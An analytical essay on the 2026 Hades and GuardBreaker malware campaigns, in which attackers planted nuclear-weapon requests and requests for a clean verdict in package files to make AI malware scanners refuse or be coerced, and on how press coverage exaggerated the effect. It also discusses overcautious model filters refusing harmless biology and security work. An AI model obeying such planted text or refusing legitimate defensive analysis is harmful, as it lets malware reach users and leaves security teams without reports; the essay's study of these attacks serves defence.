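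Socket published its carefully worded report around 8 June. The company wrote that the planted comment "appears designed" for AI analysis and could cause a refusal "in weak pipelines", and that conventional detection still worked. It called the malware a stealer because the malware collects passwords and access keys.

Plumb (2026) covered the same campaign in *Meet Hades*, for the trade site InfoWorld on 9 June, working from StepSecurity's account, in which the planted text is a request for a clean verdict. David Shipley of Beauceron Security told Plumb that language models are "incredibly susceptible to social engineering". He complained that models are too easy to persuade, whereas people who read Socket's account tended to conclude that models are too quick to refuse.

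John Scott-Railton, who investigates spyware at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, developed that second complaint in a widely shared post. He argued that AI companies focus on the harm a model could directly help someone do and neglect how attackers can exploit the resulting refusals.

By 12 June, Tom's Hardware had brought the story to a general technology audience with *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts*. The article mentions an X user who asked Claude Fable 5 to scan the file and got a "Chat paused" message. It rightly calls this test "by no means scientific", since one person tried one file, and the malware itself might have caused the pause. But it then suggests that a developer who asked about the package might hear that it was safe. The test doesn't support that, because a paused chat obviously shows that the model hasn't finished.

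Other people had little time to repeat the test, because the US export controls took Fable 5 offline on 12 June. The model was still unavailable when Schneier posted the story on his security blog on 18 June and again on 24 June. Both posts consist of one introductory sentence and a long quotation from Socket, including its caveat, and Schneier takes no position on refusals in either.

In July the story also reached people who want to keep AI away from their writing. *Exploiting Thoughtcrime in LLMs* (danq.me, 2026) says that consent-based systems for controlling AI bots "seem to be falling flat", which makes sabotage more appealing. According to a footnote, the planted text probably has little or no effect on conventional security software.

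### Why Fable 5's launch mattered

Fable 5 came out the day after the infected bioinformatics packages did. Some users soon complained about fallbacks after harmless messages, such as a question about protein. The malware story suggested that these overcautious filters could also be a security risk.

Clauday's *Hades Malware Turns AI Safety Refusals Into Camouflage* linked the malware to Anthropic's promotion of Fable 5's biology and cyber safeguards. It called the timing "almost too clean" because attackers had shown how useful these filters were as camouflage only days after that promotion. But the Hades packages came out before Fable 5 launched, so the attackers must have had earlier models in mind, or AI scanners in general.

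The two complaints also need different fixes, since a narrower biology classifier may still block an explicit request for a weapon. So someone could think Fable 5's original filter was far too broad and still doubt that relaxing it would have helped against Hades.

Clauday concludes that defenders now need models that can read forbidden content and keep analyzing, and that consumer models can't do this. Cohen's test is a counterexample to the second claim, because ordinary ChatGPT read the planted passage and still identified the malware.

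### What changed in the retelling

Socket had described an attempt that might work against badly designed scanners, but several later accounts said it had succeeded. The table compares accounts of Socket's findings.

| Account | Date in 2026 | Effect on AI scanners | Says other detection still works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socket | About 8 June | Can cause refusals in weak systems | Yes |
| Tom's Hardware | By 12 June | Headline: tricks them; article: might stop them | Yes |
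| Report's *Hackers use nuclear weapon prompts to bypass AI safety systems* (2026) | 12 June | Caused some models to stop | Yes |
| Clauday | June | The scan stops and the payload goes unread | No |
| Schneier | 18 June | An effort to stop analysis | Yes |
| WinBuzzer's *PyPI Malware Wave Exposes Weak AI Malware Scanner Boundary* | 21 June | Can distract badly designed scanners | Yes |

Accounts of the request for a clean verdict changed in the same way. Plumb quotes StepSecurity's warning that scanners "can be coerced" if they don't separate the file from their own instructions, but also states that the attackers can evade detection. The security company Morphisec went further, writing, "The models comply. The malware ships." Someone who read only Clauday would think the models had refused to work rather than obeyed the attacker.

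Report, an Azerbaijani news agency, made the evidence sound stronger when it retold the story. It cited Tom's Hardware but presented the X user's single attempt as a finding by researchers "during testing". In its headline, it also wrongly described the trick as an attempt to bypass a safety system, when the trick works only if the safety system reacts.

The same article attributes infections in 37 Python packages and 106 JavaScript packages to Hades, but Socket's figures cover the wider campaign, including the earlier Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma waves. Hades mainly affected Python packages, so most of that total belongs to the other waves.

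Schneier uses the word "spyware" in his title and introduction, although the passage he quotes doesn't use it. The malware does collect secrets, but "spyware" normally suggests software that watches a person, and it doesn't convey that the worm can use stolen credentials to infect more packages. A programmer who thinks of Hades as spyware may delete it and forget to replace the stolen keys. The security company Aviatrix later used the word too, and wrote that the planted text causes AI tools to refuse or misclassify the malware, "thereby evading detection".

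### The second round

ESET's discovery of GuardBreaker revived the story at the end of August. Antipov (2026) reported it on the Russian site SecurityLab on 30 August. The headline was that the hackers had found a new way to outwit AI, but his summary was more careful and described only the purpose of the planted phrase.

Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware to trip AI safety* (2026) followed a day later. It described only an attempt to trip AI safety measures, but its opening sentence called the attackers "Russian state hackers". ESET had called the group "Russia-aligned", which does not necessarily mean it is part of the Russian government.

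RBC-Ukraine's *Російські хакери "ламають" ШІ-захист* said that GuardBreaker forces language models to refuse, leaving the malware unnoticed. It also said that most modern AI scanners pass the start of a file to a model without clearly isolating it. Socket had said this only of weak scanners. The article claimed that the leak of the worm's source code in May led other groups, including pro-government Russian ones, to begin adopting such methods. That is plausible, since anyone could copy the idea from the June coverage. But ESET, whose full article appeared on 10 September, cites the Hades text only as a similar attempt and doesn't claim that UAC-0099 copied it.

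Some retellings were more careful. BugsToday and the Japanese publisher ITmedia both described the comment's aim without claiming that it had worked.

### What the audience figures can tell us

The available figures are small and hard to compare. Clauday recorded 223 points for the story on Hacker News, a forum where programmers vote for links. A copy of the forum's entry for Plumb's article shows one point and no comments, but the copy may date from minutes after the link was posted. The number 6,436 beside the date of Antipov's article on SecurityLab is probably a count of page views. Schneier's two posts drew six and five comments.

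These numbers show that some people noticed the story, but not how many agreed with Scott-Railton, because people also vote for links they find alarming, funny or wrong. People who comment on security blogs are also more likely than most to have had a model refuse their work.

Most of the June coverage was based on Socket's and StepSecurity's reports, supplemented by the X user's test. More articles based on those reports would have made the trick better known without adding evidence that it worked.

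### First-order safety and second-order blind spots

Scott-Railton uses "first-order safety" to mean preventing a model from directly helping someone cause harm. Second-order effects come from how other people respond to those safeguards. He reasons that models refuse predictably, so attackers can map what they refuse, and that defenders depend on the same models. He concludes that a heavy emphasis on first-order safety would create second-order blind spots that attackers can find and use.

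Models are less predictable than this suggests. In Cohen's test, the same file stopped Claude but not ChatGPT, and in Guzmán Lorenzo's, weapons text had no effect on Claude. Scott-Railton could reply that an attacker doesn't need to predict the result, because adding a comment takes almost no effort. Whether a comment that works only sometimes is enough for the attacker depends on how many scanners read the file.

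Suppose a passage stops a scanner 35% of the time, roughly the success rate Cisco Talos found for the best evasion techniques, and that any scanner that isn't stopped catches the malware. If three companies scan a public package independently, all three fail only about 4% of the time (0.35 × 0.35 × 0.35), and a single detection can get the package removed for everyone. If all three use the same model, they may fail together, which could raise the figure to nearly 35%. The figure is also 35% when the attacker has one target with one scanner. Unpredictable refusals are therefore a bigger problem for someone who publishes malware publicly than for a group like UAC-0099.

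Attackers can easily learn roughly what models refuse, because developers announce it. The exact boundary is harder to work out, because developers keep retuning their classifiers and probing a hosted model leaves records. But an attacker who plants a blatant request for help building a nuclear weapon doesn't need to know the exact boundary.

Clive Robinson, a regular commenter on Schneier's blog, argued that because some text will always get past a guardrail, some text will always trigger one. That doesn't strictly follow, because a filter that blocked nothing could never be triggered. But no major developer wants such a filter for text about weapons, so he is probably right in practice.

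It is harder to establish how much defenders depend on these models. WinBuzzer treats the problem as one of order. A scanner that calls a model too early can be diverted, but conventional tools can still examine the file. Endor Labs had the six bioinformatics packages quarantined within half an hour. Morphisec, however, points out that defenders turned to AI because there are too many packages for people to read.

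Socket's AI scanner generated an explanation of what one malicious package from the Hades wave did, and a commenter on Schneier's blog wondered whether this meant that the planted text had failed to stop the scanner. The result doesn't show that, because the package was the fake LangChain add-on, which came without the file containing the text.

Hugging Face's July incident is better evidence of dependence, though the consultancy LRQA exaggerated it. LRQA wrote that the models had refused "any cybersecurity related queries", but Hugging Face had described blocked requests that contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then found another model and finished the job within hours. Cisco Talos now urges security leaders to make sure they have "the final say over their AI's capabilities", which suggests that many don't yet. So the premise is true of some defenders, but they can change that.

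Even if the premises are true, they show only that refusals can create blind spots, not that a *heavy emphasis* on refusals is to blame. A developer that set very few restrictions would probably still have its models refuse to help build a nuclear weapon, which is the request UAC-0099 planted. The evidence that stricter models are easier to jam is thin and comes mostly from small, old models.

A narrower version of the argument is more convincing. A company that checks only whether harmful requests get through will not notice when its classifier blocks a report about malware. Its safeguards could score better on every test it runs while becoming easier to use against defenders. The company could fix this by also testing for induced refusals, without making weapons a lower priority.

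### Is the scanner to blame?

Security companies mostly blamed the scanner's design. Socket called the vulnerable tools "naive", and ESET's Juraj Janosik told Help Net Security that "instead of overreliance on AI, we should support security teams". ESET sells the kind of layered protection he recommends, but Cohen's and Socket's technical findings support his advice.

This doesn't fully answer Scott-Railton. An attacker needs both a model that refuses and a scanner that mishandles the refusal, so fixing either one would keep the malware from getting past the scanner. The company that runs the scanner can usually act sooner, but a fix to the classifier would help every customer at once. A better scanner would also only alert somebody that the analysis is missing, without recovering it.

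A team that gets many false alarms may decide to let code through whenever its AI reviewer fails and check the failures later. If many of those alarms come from refusals of harmless code, the AI developer's overcautious classifier is partly responsible for the careless design that attackers exploit.

### Does the trick hide malware or expose it?

Zack Korman, another participant in the online discussion, thought the trick was more likely to expose malware than to hide it. Ordinary software has no reason to contain a request for a nuclear weapon, so the text is a warning sign to anyone who notices it.

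Some simple algebra shows when he is right. Let *d* be the share of malicious files that the model catches when it reads them, *r* the share of files for which the planted text causes a refusal, and *f* the share of refusals after which the scanner lets the file through. Assume that a person catches the malware in every other refused file. The share of malicious files that get through is then:

without planted text: 1 − *d*

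with planted text: *r* × *f* + (1 − *r*) × (1 − *d*)

The second number is larger whenever *f* is larger than 1 − *d*, so the trick helps attackers if scanners let refused files through more often than the model misses malware it has read. The refusal rate *r* affects how much attackers gain or lose, but not whether they gain or lose.

Suppose the model catches 90% of malware and the text an attacker adds causes a refusal 35% of the time. If scanners let through half of the refused files, the share of malware that gets past them rises from 10% to 24%. If they let through only 5% of the refused files, it falls to about 8%, and the attacker would have been better off without the text. Nobody has published how often real scanners let refused files through, so we can't tell which case is more realistic.

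The break-even point also falls as models improve, which gives attackers more reason to keep a better model from reading the file at all. Against a model that catches 99% of malware, the trick helps the attacker if scanners let through more than 1% of refused files. But if a conventional text search can recognize the planted passage, Korman's view is stronger than this calculation suggests.

### Dual-use safeguards and the comparison with censorship

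Peter Henderson, who studies AI and law at Princeton University, argued more broadly that safeguards are dual-use. The same refusal can stop someone from getting weapons instructions and stop a defender from getting a malware report. The interest in planted text on danq.me points to another use, since a blogger might welcome a refusal that a security team would want to avoid.

Henderson's description seems right, but it doesn't show whether a particular safeguard is worth having. Locks are also dual-use in this sense, because a burglar can lock the owner out. A safeguard's worth depends on how the harm it prevents compares with the harm it makes possible, and developers have published much more about the harm prevented.

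Other critics compared refusals to censorship that burdens only law-abiding people, such as honest researchers. They argued that serious criminals will find the information elsewhere, and pointed out that the basic principles of nuclear weapons are public and that the real obstacle is getting the material. Some recalled earlier panics over *The Anarchist Cookbook*, a 1971 book with instructions for making explosives and drugs.

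Defenders of refusals replied that small obstacles deter many people who are somewhat interested in causing harm but not very determined. They also argued that a model differs from a book because it can correct a beginner's mistakes. The argument about materials is strong for nuclear weapons but weaker for hacking, which requires little more than a computer. Anthropic has also documented malicious users whose requests Claude refused, so refusals don't burden only the law-abiding.

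The comparison also fits Hades poorly. Its creators planted a request for weapons instructions but had no use for an answer. A scanner could refuse to give those instructions and still report what the rest of the file does, so defenders don't need developers to lift the restriction on weapons help.

AI developers said little in this argument, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have replied publicly to Scott-Railton. The closest any developer came to a defence was Anthropic's September threat report (Anthropic, 2026), in which the company says it used what it learned from disrupting misuse to strengthen its safeguards. That supports first-order safety, whereas Scott-Railton's complaint was about its side effects.
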